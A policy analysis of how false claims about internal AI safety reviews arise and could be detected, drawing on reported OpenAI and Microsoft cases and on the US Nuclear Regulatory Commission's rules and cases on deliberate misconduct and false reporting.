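# Detecting false claims about safety reviews at AI developers

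## False claims about AI safety reviews: known cases and kinds

A safety review at a company that builds AI models is an assessment by the company's own staff of whether it may release or use a model or feature. The review ends in approval, conditional approval, or rejection. The company then describes the review to its directors, business partners, governments, and the public. Very few of these people can see the review itself, so the rest have to rely on the company's account.

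A claim about a safety review is a claim about the model's review status, meaning whether a required review took place, on which version of the model, with what result and under which conditions. Whether the claim is true does not depend on how good the review was. The quality of a review is hard to judge. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called the making of AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" in a deposition that Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom, implying that nobody has a settled way to test them for safety. Review status is much easier to establish, because someone either approved the model on a certain day or did not, and in principle there is a record.

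Three cases, all involving OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, have become public in some detail. In each, people say that a claim about a safety review was false or that a review was skipped without the directors hearing of it. All the cases may involve OpenAI partly because a lawsuit put its former executives under oath, and this is not evidence that other developers report more accurately.

### Who decides, and who relies on the decision

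A developer normally sets out what needs reviewing in a safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it requires before going ahead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold before deploying it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open new routes. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, examines the safeguards and may recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) calls for the company to monitor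 its most capable models for early signs of dangerous capabilities and to assess a model more deeply if it finds them.

OpenAI's directors can also delay a launch, through the board's Safety and Security Committee together with the full board, until the company has dealt with a safety concern. But OpenAI said that company leadership briefs the committee on the evaluations, so the directors learn about a launch's safety largely from the managers responsible for it.

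All three cases centred on an older body, the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed OpenAI models before release. The panel was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. In a paper for the British government, Microsoft (2023) said that the two companies set up the process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". For each review, staff prepared detailed written material on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then did a second review of its own to assess how the model worked inside a product, where engineers can add further safeguards and measure their effect.

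It is harder to establish exactly what a review covers, because a model keeps changing. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers then go on adjusting the model and adding features, filters and instructions around it. In the spring of 2024, when OpenAI was short of time to test GPT-4o, a company representative described a "fallback plan", according to an account in the Sun Journal. If the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. For a few weeks, then, the claim "GPT-4o has passed its tests" would have been true of the earlier version but not yet of the newer one.

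The people who rely on claims about safety reviews differ in how easily they can check them. An executive at the company, who needs to know whether to send a model for review or let it proceed, can usually call whoever made the decision. A board director sees the company a few times a year, and a customer has only a web page to rely on. Governments rely on what developers send them, and the law increasingly requires developers to send information. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026).

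### Late 2022: three enhancements and one approval

OpenAI was then a business controlled by a nonprofit, whose directors were supposed to oversee it. In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman, who was and remains OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors that the joint safety panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the then-unreleased GPT-4. Toner later learned that the panel had approved only one. This account comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, excerpted in that newspaper in March 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises it.

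Toner found out by asking for the documentation, which matters more here than how many enhancements there were. That detail comes from Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman with Andrew Marantz for the New Yorker. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported on their article when it appeared in April 2026. According to Farrow's summary, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, the papers showed that the panel had not approved "the most controversial features". The two accounts are consistent, but neither establishes what happened to the unapproved features. The panel might have rejected them, still been considering them, or never received them.

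The evidence for this case is journalism, based mostly on what insiders told reporters. Toner has described the general pattern publicly. In *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, a May 2024 episode of the TED AI Show podcast, she said that Altman "on multiple occasions" gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly know how well those processes worked. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying on the same programme that Altman always had "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation"; OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she called two published accounts of the firing broadly right but declined to vouch for every detail. Her statements are useful evidence, but much weaker than if a director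 had confirmed on the record that she was told three and found one.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In the same months, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine on users in India. By late November 2022, some of them were complaining on a Microsoft forum about the chatbot's behaviour, Futurism reported the following year. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4, and the deployment safety board had not yet evaluated it.

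Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, testified to that last fact in federal court in Oakland in May 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but the precedent bothered her because the company would need processes that people reliably followed once the technology became more powerful. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Elon Musk's side paid as an expert witness, made much the same point, saying that if something needs a safety review, the review has to happen.

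It is less clear who told whom what. The Indian news site Madhyamam, drawing on the New Yorker investigation, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The directors therefore learned of the skipped review through a chance conversation rather than a document request or audit. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored".

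On these accounts, Altman stayed silent rather than making a false statement, and how bad the silence was depends on what he knew that day. Hagey wrote that he failed to tell the directors about the test, which suggests he knew of it, but Madhyamam wrote that nobody disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time. Windows Central noted that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

The flat misstatement in this case came from Microsoft, speaking to reporters. In early 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, later told the New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4. The company then confirmed that they had. The use of GPT-4 in India is therefore the best established fact in any of the three cases, because Microsoft had the most reason to deny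 it and still confirmed it after its initial denial.

### An exemption from the legal department

The third case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and a 2023 conversation between two executives. In a video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the conversation, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had determined a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board.

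When Mira Murati was asked whether, as she understood it, Sam Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, The Verge).

Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the panel. If her account is right, the false claim failed after one conversation with the supposed source of the exemption.

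A second document gives Murati's account only limited independent support. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the deployment safety board). In a deposition on 1 October 2025, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati, and that he had believed her. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge was a mistake, he called such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

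The memo and the testimony therefore both rely on the same witness, with screenshots as support. The screenshots add some weight because they date from the time of the events, three years before the testimony. Kwon's own account under oath, or a written legal opinion from 2023, would settle the matter.

Murati's interests are mixed. She now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported her testimony that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify firing him. One would not expect that from an enemy. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, thought her documents mostly confused her own story. When a lawyer asked whether by autumn 2023 she had perceived Altman as candid with her, she paused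 for a long time and said "not always", according to a reporter's post that Harrison Dupré (2026) reproduced in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. I find her answer more believable because it is measured.

### The replies, the inquiry and the verdict

OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with them. Within days, nearly all of the company's employees had threatened to leave and he had returned. Testifying in May 2026 in a case brought by Musk, Altman gave a general answer to the charge of dishonesty: "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). OpenAI's position was that Musk, who owns a rival AI company, had sued mainly to undermine a competitor (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With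 Musk*).

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, and not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. That list does not include statements to the directors themselves, which are the subject of the late 2022 case. Altman could have misinformed the directors about a safety review even if they did not fire him over product safety, since a misinformed director loses trust whether or not the product is dangerous.

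Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also did not settle whether Altman told the truth about three enhancements or a legal exemption. Musk had sued on the grounds that OpenAI improperly became a for-profit company and abandoned its charitable goals, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The allegations about Altman's truthfulness bore on his credibility as a witness, but they were not the claim on trial.

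### Five kinds of false claim

The simplest false claim is that a review took place when none did. None of the three cases is a confirmed example, though the unapproved enhancements of 2022 would be one if nobody ever submitted them to the panel. A missing report is different. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* noted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without the safety report that had accompanied earlier models. Outsiders therefore learned less than usual, but the omission was not a false statement and did not prove that OpenAI had skipped the tests.

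A company may also cite a real review of a different version. It may test one checkpoint and release a later one, or add a feature after the review that changes what the model can do. GPT-4o's fallback plan shows how easily two versions can come to share a name, although nobody has alleged that OpenAI misreported which one it tested. Such false claims can be unintentional, because the person announcing the result often does not know that the engineers have since switched to another version.

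A company can truthfully say that a model was reviewed without disclosing that the review came after release. In 2023, Microsoft correctly told the British government that GPT-4 had gone through the deployment safety board, but the statement did not disclose that people in India had used the model before the board evaluated it. Testing such a claim requires the date of the board's decision, the date outsiders first used the model, and an agreed meaning of "release". A company might say that a limited trial in one country does not count. That would be hard to argue for Bing, because Microsoft's description of what triggered a review included downstream deployment, unless the rules in 2022 were narrower than the ones it described a year later.

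Even if a review covered the right version and happened in time, someone can misreport its result or conditions. The late 2022 statement is an example of this if the panel had considered all three enhancements and approved only one. Conditions are especially easy to leave out. "Approved for a small group of testers, with the filter switched on" can become "approved" after two retellings, and each person who passed it on may have thought the rest was a minor detail.

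An invented exemption is in some ways the hardest of these false claims to detect, because there would be no record of a review even if the exemption were genuine. Investigators can expose the claim only by asking the person who supposedly granted the exemption or by checking a written copy of it. This is why Murati's visit to Kwon worked when a search for review records would not have.

### Lies, errors and loose wording

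Each of these false claims can be a lie, an honest error or loose wording that is true on one reading but false on the one the listener takes. The difference matters in law because penalties for false statements often depend on what the speaker knew. It also matters for detection, because a record can show that a statement was untrue without showing what the speaker believed.

The OpenAI cases are hard to classify with confidence on the public evidence. In 2022, Altman may have known that the panel had approved only one enhancement, or a subordinate may have told him that all three were fine. Toner's complaint of repeated inaccuracies makes innocent mistakes less likely, but she was one of the people who fired him, and the pattern she described depends on the accuracy of the individual incidents. In the exemption case, the headlines went further than the quoted testimony. Murati said that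 what Altman told her was not true, but she also spoke of "misalignment" between him and Kwon, which could describe a misunderstanding as well as a lie. Kwon might have given a hedged answer about what the rules strictly required, and Altman might have taken it as a yes.

Microsoft's phrase about "earlier models" looks most like loose wording. A test that began in 2020 must have begun on earlier models, but Microsoft did not say what was running two years later. Shaw's denial to the New York Times was clearly worded but wrong. It is not publicly known whether Shaw knew it was wrong or was repeating what colleagues had told him.

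People relying on a claim may need to know whether a falsehood was material, meaning able to influence their decision, before they ask whether the speaker intended it. A director who believes that a panel has approved three controversial features has no reason to ask about them, whether the chief executive lied or was careless. McCauley told the court that the directors did not have much confidence that the information reaching them allowed informed decisions. By then they could no longer tell which of the chief executive's statements needed checking, and a board that meets a few times a year cannot check them all.

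## The nuclear rule against deliberate false statements

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. Its inspectors visit plants but cannot watch every test, so they rely heavily on what plant staff write down, much as a company director relies on other people's reports. The NRC (2025) explains in its Enforcement Policy that many systems for monitoring safety depend on complete, accurate and timely records, which is why even an accidental reporting failure matters.

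Section 50.9 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.9) requires companies to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) complete and accurate information. 10 CFR 50.5, the Deliberate Misconduct Rule, also applies to individuals and makes them answerable for what they tell their own employer.

### What the company owes

The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (10 CFR 50.9, 1987) requires any information that a reactor licence holder or applicant gives the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records that the law or a licence requires the company to keep, even if the government never asks for them.

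That wording includes no requirement of intent, so a company that sends in a wrong figure by mistake has broken the rule if the figure was material. What the company knew affects only how the NRC responds.

The company must also volunteer some information. If it identifies something as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security, it must tell the NRC's regional office within two working days. It breaks this part of the rule only if it fails to report information that it has itself identified as significant. If staff never ask what a worrying reading means, the company has nothing it must report under this part. People who would rather not know are an even greater problem with individuals than with companies.

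### What individuals owe

The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, gives the current wording of 10 CFR 50.5 under the title *Deliberate misconduct* (1998). The rule applies to licence holders, applicants and their employees. It also applies to contractors, suppliers, consultants and their employees if they knowingly provide goods or services that relate to the licensed work. A person doesn't need a licence to be covered, so the rule applies to a subcontractor's technician as well as a utility's chief nuclear officer.

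These people may not engage in deliberate misconduct that causes the company to violate an NRC requirement, or deliberately submit information they know is incomplete or inaccurate "in some respect material to the NRC".

For safety reviews, the most useful part of the rule is its list of recipients. A person can break the rule by giving false information to the NRC, to the licence holder or applicant, or to one of their contractors. An engineer who signs off an inspection she never did breaks the rule when she hands the form to her supervisor, even if the company never passes it on. *Deliberate Misconduct by Unlicensed Persons* (Callan, 1997), a paper that the NRC's executive director sent to the commissioners, gives the example of an employee who keeps records of equipment malfunctions and knowingly submits false ones to the employer. However, if no regulation requires the record, an inaccurate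 draft that someone keeps is not a violation until that person submits it to the company or another recipient on the list.

Without this provision, the law would often not cover the person who lied. Claims about safety usually pass through several people before they reach a regulator, and the person who finally reports them may believe they are true. If the rule covered only statements to the government, it would not apply to an engineer who invented a false report and gave it to an executive, and the executive who repeated it in good faith would be innocent. Two of the three OpenAI allegations concern statements that stayed inside the company, one to the directors and one to Mira Murati. A rule worded like 50.5 would apply to both if the speaker knew they were false and the subject was material to a regulator.

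The ban on misconduct also covers acts that "would have caused, if not detected," a violation. If a supervisor spots a faked test result and has the test redone before the company relies on it, the company has complied with its licence, but the person who faked the result is still liable. That person cannot use the defence that no harm was done because the employer caught the fake in time.

To violate the rule by making a false statement, a person must know that the information is incomplete or inaccurate. For other misconduct, the person must know either that the act would put the company in violation of an NRC requirement or that it breaks a procedure, instruction, contract or policy of the company or its contractor. So a worker who knowingly skips a step in the plant's manual cannot use ignorance of the federal regulation behind that step as a defense. *Background Information* (Evans,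 2002), an internal NRC email, gives a formula for "deliberate" that begins with knowledge of a controlling rule.

Whether a falsehood is material depends on its possible significance to the NRC, even when it is told to a shift manager. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organization, objected in the 1990s that this was too broad, because the NRC could punish someone when no violation had occurred or would have occurred. The NRC agreed that the rule allowed this but kept the wording. In Callan's paper, the agency argued that a person who knowingly gives false information on a matter material to safety regulation is a hazard, and that whether such a person should work in the industry does not depend on whether a violation occurred.

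### Why the NRC made the rule, and then widened it

The NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014) describes the problems that led to the Deliberate Misconduct Rule in 1991. When a nuclear company caught an employee in wilful wrongdoing, it could dismiss that person, sometimes on the NRC's orders. The employee could then take a job at another plant without the NRC's knowledge, and the new employer would not know about the offence. Contractors' wilful acts had also put licence holders in violation, but the NRC's procedures allowed it to issue orders only to the licence holders.

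Under the 1991 rules, the NRC can bar an individual from all the work it licenses for a set period, even if they change employers. It can also require that person to notify the agency before returning.

The NRC's first draft, in 1990, was broader than the final rule. It also covered people who acted with careless disregard, which it described as reckless or callous indifference to one's responsibilities or to the consequences of one's actions. Commenters warned that the threat of personal liability for careless disregard would discourage people from nuclear work, and the NRC narrowed the rule to deliberate acts. It also promised that conscientious people had nothing to fear from honest mistakes. The commissioners expected the narrowed rule to cover roughly the same conduct as the criminal law, and it did for nearly twenty years, until a case arising from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

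The new rule soon proved to have a different kind of gap, because it covered only people working for companies that already held a licence. In November 1991 the NRC revoked the licence of a doctor, Randall Orem, after learning that his application contained false information. A consultant had prepared the application and supplied the false information, but the NRC could not act against the consultant, who had been working for an applicant. The NRC (1998) cited this case when it announced that it was extending the rule to applicants and to their employees and consultants. The revision also covered holders of design certifications and of several other approvals. The staff expected fewer than ten extra enforcement cases a year.

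The Nuclear Energy Institute opposed the extension. It accepted that deliberate misinformation could be dangerous but argued that this was already deterred by 18 U.S.C. 1001, which makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a false statement to a federal agency on any subject. The NRC replied that the statute doesn't cover other kinds of deliberate misconduct, such as skipping a required test, and that officials are more likely to use civil penalties because they are milder than prison. The second point seems right to me, since a regulator that can respond to a lie only by referring it to prosecutors will let many lies go unpunished.

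Both duties are still current. The NRC has repeated them in Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules, under *Deliberate misconduct* and *Completeness and accuracy of information* in the eCFR.

### From honest error to deliberate falsehood

The NRC sorts violations partly by state of mind. The lowest level is honest error, which includes ordinary negligence. The next is careless disregard, which in the Enforcement Policy means reckless indifference to whether a requirement exists, what it means or whether it applies. The person suspects that an act might be a violation and goes ahead without finding out. The highest level is deliberate misconduct, in which the person knows the act is a violation. In the policy, "willfulness" covers both careless disregard and deliberate misconduct.

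Severity also depends on what the NRC would have done if it had known the truth. The agency grades violations from Severity Level I, the worst, to Level IV, and its published examples for false information take both considerations into account. The examples of careless and deliberate falsehood concern a "licensee official", which generally means a first-line supervisor or anyone more senior.

| If the NRC had known the truth, it would probably have... | Honest error | Careless disregard | Deliberate falsehood |
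|---|---|---|---|
| ordered the company to stop work, or taken other immediate action | Level II | Level I | Level I |
| reconsidered a regulatory position or begun a substantial further inquiry | Level III | Level II | Level II |

The two right-hand columns are identical. In the examples, the company's violation is at the same level whether a supervisor lies or passes on false information without caring whether it is true. The important distinction for the company is therefore between honest error and anything worse, while for the individual it is between careless disregard and knowledge, because the Deliberate Misconduct Rule applies only to people who know the information is false.

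For less serious violations, the company usually gets a written notice and has to explain what it will change. At Level IV it can often avoid a formal citation by fixing the problem, although wilfulness normally rules this out. The NRC considers a fine for any violation at Level III or above. The base fine for a power reactor is $360,000, which the agency can raise. It can also suspend or revoke the licence. In practice the fines are mostly small. Those proposed in 2025 totalled $203,400 over 12 cases, two of them involving wilfulness, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

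Individuals rarely pay fines. The usual sanctions are a notice of violation or a ban from NRC-licensed work, normally for no more than five years, though the agency can make the ban permanent in significant cases. Five years is the NRC's starting point when both the violation and the person's responsibilities were serious. It generally doesn't act against employees if bad training or inadequate procedures caused the violation. Reactor operators are an exception to the requirement of deliberate misconduct. Because they hold personal licences, the NRC can act against them for lesser faults, though it seldom does so when the violation was not wilful.

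The Justice Department can also prosecute false statements under 18 U.S.C. 1001, and a wilful breach of the Deliberate Misconduct Rule can itself be a crime under the Atomic Energy Act.

The policy also encourages prompt correction. If a company finds and reports its own error before the NRC has relied on the information or asked about it, the agency generally takes no action. Once the NRC has done either, it will normally take some action even if a correction follows. A company that recognises an uncorrected error as significant but doesn't report it may get a separate citation for that failure.

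The NRC gives spoken statements more latitude because people have less chance to check what they say. It does not normally punish an unsworn oral statement that turns out to be wrong unless the speaker showed at least careless disregard. But it may act on an innocent mistake if a company official was giving the NRC significant information, or if the company received a transcript or summary containing the mistake and did not correct it in good time. Writing down what someone said and sending it back to them is an easy precaution. If OpenAI's directors had done this in the winter of 2022, Sam Altman would have had to confirm or correct in writing his claim about three approved enhancements.

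The NRC (2026) revised the policy in February 2026. It listed changes to the guidance on individuals and to several examples of violations, but none to the definitions of intent. In July, the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) added guidance on people who report wrongdoing after engaging in deliberate misconduct themselves.

### Davis-Besse

The best-known test of these rules came from the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. Its reactor sits in a steel vessel with a domed lid, and control rods move in and out of the core through 69 nozzles in the lid. The water inside is at about 2,000 pounds per square inch and contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but corrodes steel if it leaks. During the 1990s, some reactors of this type developed cracks where the nozzles met the lid. Engineers feared that a nozzle could break off and shoot out,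 letting cooling water escape through the hole.

In August 2001 the NRC told operators of such reactors to report how susceptible their plants were to cracking, how they had checked for it and what they planned to do next. Any company that did not intend to inspect its reactor lid by 31 December had to justify running past that date. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran Davis-Besse, had scheduled a shutdown for the following spring and did not want an earlier one. Over the next months it sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough to show that the plant could run safely until the spring shutdown.

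NRC staff recommended an immediate shutdown. Senior officials overruled them and agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying*. The company had gained 47 days. In March, with the reactor shut down, workers found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid, where leaking coolant had corroded the steel.

The Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) set out the charges against two former employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and a former contractor, Rodney Cook. Prosecutors alleged that the three had lied in the letters about how thorough the inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 had been. According to prosecutors, they had falsely written that engineers could inspect certain parts of the lid and had completed procedures for controlling boric acid corrosion. Geisen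 and Siemaszko also faced a charge over photographs whose captions wrongly suggested that conditions for a visual inspection were generally good.

At that date these were accusations against the three men. The company, however, admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that the government could prove that employees acting on its behalf had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. That admission concerns the company's conduct and does not establish which employee knew what.

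The false report about the corrosion procedures is equivalent to the simplest false claim about an AI model, that a required review took place when it did not. The claim about the inspections is subtler, because they had taken place and the alleged lie was about how much of the lid they covered. An AI developer could similarly cite a real safety evaluation but overstate the range of dangerous behaviour it tested for.

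The letters were almost certainly material. The NRC later said it would never have agreed to the February date if it had known the condition of the lid. That puts the falsehoods in the top row of the severity examples in today's policy, and at Level I if a supervisor knew or did not care that they were untrue.

FirstEnergy paid a $5.45 million civil penalty in April 2005, the largest in US nuclear history at the time. It was about fifteen times today's base penalty for a reactor. The January 2006 settlement added $28 million, of which about $23.7 million went to the Treasury and $4.3 million to community projects such as wetland restoration. The Justice Department said the penalty reflected the revenue the company had earned by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspections.

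Dennis Kucinich, a congressman from Cleveland, called the settlement a slap on the wrist. The Blade reported that FirstEnergy had spent about $605 million on a new lid, other modifications and replacement electricity during the two years the plant stood idle, around eighteen times the two penalties together. That gives Kucinich some support, but it also means the damaged reactor cost the company far more than the legal penalties did. A company bears costs like that only if its lie hides a real defect and the defect comes to light. People deciding whether to lie will often be betting that there is no defect, so for them the legal penalty is most of the deterrent.

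The bans on individuals show why the NRC wanted a sanction that would still apply when a person changed employers. After leaving Davis-Besse, Geisen had gone to work as an engineer at the Kewaunee nuclear plant in Wisconsin, the kind of move the 1990 draft was meant to cover. The NRC barred Siemaszko from the industry for five years in 2005 and Geisen for five years in January 2006. It barred Prasoon Goyal, a design engineer who cooperated with prosecutors, for one year.

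Nobody higher up faced criminal charges. The US attorney, Gregory White, said the grand jury had looked at other people but there was not enough evidence to indict more senior officials. Siemaszko maintained that the company had ignored his demands for more maintenance on the lid in 2000, and two watchdog groups accused the NRC of helping to make him a scapegoat. The available evidence does not settle whether they were right. The case does fit a general weakness of rules that depend on what people knew. The people who assemble a false report leave drafts and emails behind, while an executive who approves the final text can say he trusted it.

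### One man, two verdicts

In an order dated 4 January 2006, the NRC accused Geisen of contributing to submissions that he knew were materially incomplete or inaccurate. The order took effect immediately. Federal prosecutors then charged him under 18 U.S.C. 1001 on the same facts. Geisen fought both cases, and they ended differently.

At the criminal trial, the judge told the jurors that they could convict Geisen if they found either that he knew the statements were false or that he acted with deliberate ignorance, meaning that he had avoided learning facts that he suspected would show them to be false. The jury found him guilty without saying on which ground. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2010 and held that the evidence was sufficient on either ground.

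Meanwhile, Geisen had challenged his ban before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, the NRC's own tribunal. The agency's staff tried to use his conviction to win the case through collateral estoppel, a doctrine that stops a person convicted of a crime from disputing, in a later civil case, any fact that the conviction required. But the Deliberate Misconduct Rule requires knowledge, and the staff conceded that deliberate ignorance did not meet that standard. Nobody could tell whether the jurors had based their verdict on knowledge or on deliberate ignorance, so the board refused to treat it as proof that Geisen knew.

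So the staff had to prove their case from the beginning. After a hearing, the board ruled in August 2009 that the staff had not shown that Geisen knew the statements were false. By then, more than three and a half years of the five-year ban had passed. The commissioners upheld the ruling the following year.

A jury convicted Geisen beyond reasonable doubt, but a tribunal cleared him on the same facts under a lower standard of proof. The NRC called this result an anomaly. The usual explanation, a gap in the rule, is only partly right. In *NEI Comments on Proposed Changes to Deliberate Misconduct and Immediate Effectives Rules*, Ginsberg (2014), general counsel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, pointed out that the gap only prevented the NRC staff from relying on the conviction. The staff still had a full opportunity to prove that Geisen knew his statements were false, and failed to do so. They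 had also told the tribunal that the evidence for knowledge was much stronger than any evidence for deliberate ignorance.

Ginsberg also quoted the board, whose members did not think the facts fitted deliberate ignorance either, because Geisen's whole defence was that he had believed what he submitted. If they were right, a wider rule would not have caught him at a hearing. It would only have let the staff skip the hearing and rely on the jury's verdict, whichever ground the jurors had chosen. The jury and the board seem to have disagreed about what was in Geisen's mind in the autumn of 2001, and rewording the rule could not have resolved that.

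### The standard that the NRC turned down

In February 2014 the NRC proposed adding deliberate ignorance to the rule. The new wording would have applied to a person who believed that information was very probably incomplete or inaccurate and who deliberately acted to avoid finding out. It would clearly have covered a manager who suspected that a test never took place, told the staff not to send the log, and then reported the test as done. The proposal had parallel wording for other kinds of misconduct.

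Both parts of the definition came from *Global-Tech*, a 2011 Supreme Court patent case. Belief in a high probability separates deliberate ignorance from negligence, where the person may have suspected nothing. The deliberate step to avoid the truth separates it from careless disregard, where the person goes ahead without checking. According to the Court, someone who meets both conditions can almost be said to have known the facts.

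Five of the six commenters objected: the Nuclear Energy Institute, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, the STARS Alliance and two law firms. Their main complaint was that NRC staff would have to establish what a person privately believed and why that person had not checked. The defence lawyers thought it would be almost impossible to distinguish deliberate ignorance from recklessness or negligence. The objectors also argued that the new standard would seldom matter, because evidence that someone avoided the truth usually also shows that the person knew it. Several added that one disputed case in nearly 25 years did not justify rewriting a rule, and the Nuclear Energy Institute feared that the change would discourage people from working in the industry.

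The sixth commenter, James Lieberman, supported the proposal. He thought the wording clearly separated deliberate ignorance from carelessness, and he asked the NRC to publish worked examples.

The NRC (2015) dropped the idea, although it rejected much of what the opponents had said. It agreed with Lieberman that the definition was sound. It denied that the law was unsettled, since courts had applied the concept of deliberate ignorance for more than a century and only the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, had not fully accepted it. It also insisted that the Geisen case had given it adequate reason to review the rule. The commissioners dropped the idea because they thought the new standard would slow enforcement. Their staff already sorted cases into deliberate acts and other wilful ones, including careless disregard, and the new standard would add a category that differed from careless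 disregard "only in degree". The commissioners also expected that cases with proof of deliberate ignorance but not of knowledge would be rare.

The prediction is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A manager who asks not to see a log shows that he suspects what is in it, and many tribunals would infer that he knew. Others would not, and the rule requires more than suspicion. The shortage of past cases doesn't prove much either, because the staff could not bring a charge that the rule did not contain. The objectors' practical worry is stronger, because a jury and a specialist board had just reached opposite results on the simpler question of whether one man knew.

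The decision left penalties oddly distributed. If a supervisor at a nuclear plant takes care not to learn that a report is false and then submits it, the NRC can still punish the company, and can do so for wilful misconduct if it can show careless disregard. Federal prosecutors can seek a prison sentence, and in most of the country they can do so based on deliberate ignorance alone. But the NRC will not normally ban the supervisor from the industry, a milder sanction that it created for individuals, unless the supervisor holds a personal licence or NRC staff can prove actual knowledge.

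## How nuclear regulators find falsified records

In many of the best documented cases, someone caught a false entry by comparing it with a second record that its author did not control. Examining the entry alone seldom helps, because a person who invents a reading will usually pick a believable number.

### A copied survey at the Hatch plant

Radiation protection technicians measure and record radiation and contamination throughout a nuclear plant so that other workers know what protection they need. Southern Nuclear, which operates the Edwin I. Hatch plant in Georgia, noticed that some of a senior technician's 2021 readings were identical to earlier readings from the same places. The NRC described the case in a letter to him, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Office of Investigations Report 2-2023-003 and Apparent Violation* (2024).

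Identical readings are suspicious but prove little, because radiation levels in an undisturbed room may hardly change. In April 2022 the technician admitted in writing that he had submitted four surveys without walking through the areas. He said he had been unwell or busy. He also said he reused old figures when they were close to his own new readings. He claimed this was common practice, but none of his colleagues confirmed that.

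Southern Nuclear used its dosimetry records, which track how much radiation each worker has received, to identify four false surveys beyond the four the technician had admitted to. His exposure was too low for someone who had surveyed those areas, while colleagues who surveyed the same places at other times had received the expected amount. His explanation about close readings could not account for this, since he would have had to enter the areas and take readings to know they were close.

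The NRC's Office of Investigations then did its own interviews and finished its work in November 2023. The office, which dates from 1982, is the agency's law enforcement arm. Its agents average nearly two decades in federal law enforcement, according to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. They can open a case at the request of NRC officials or on their own initiative. They decide whether the evidence supports an allegation of wrongdoing, but other NRC officials choose any sanction.

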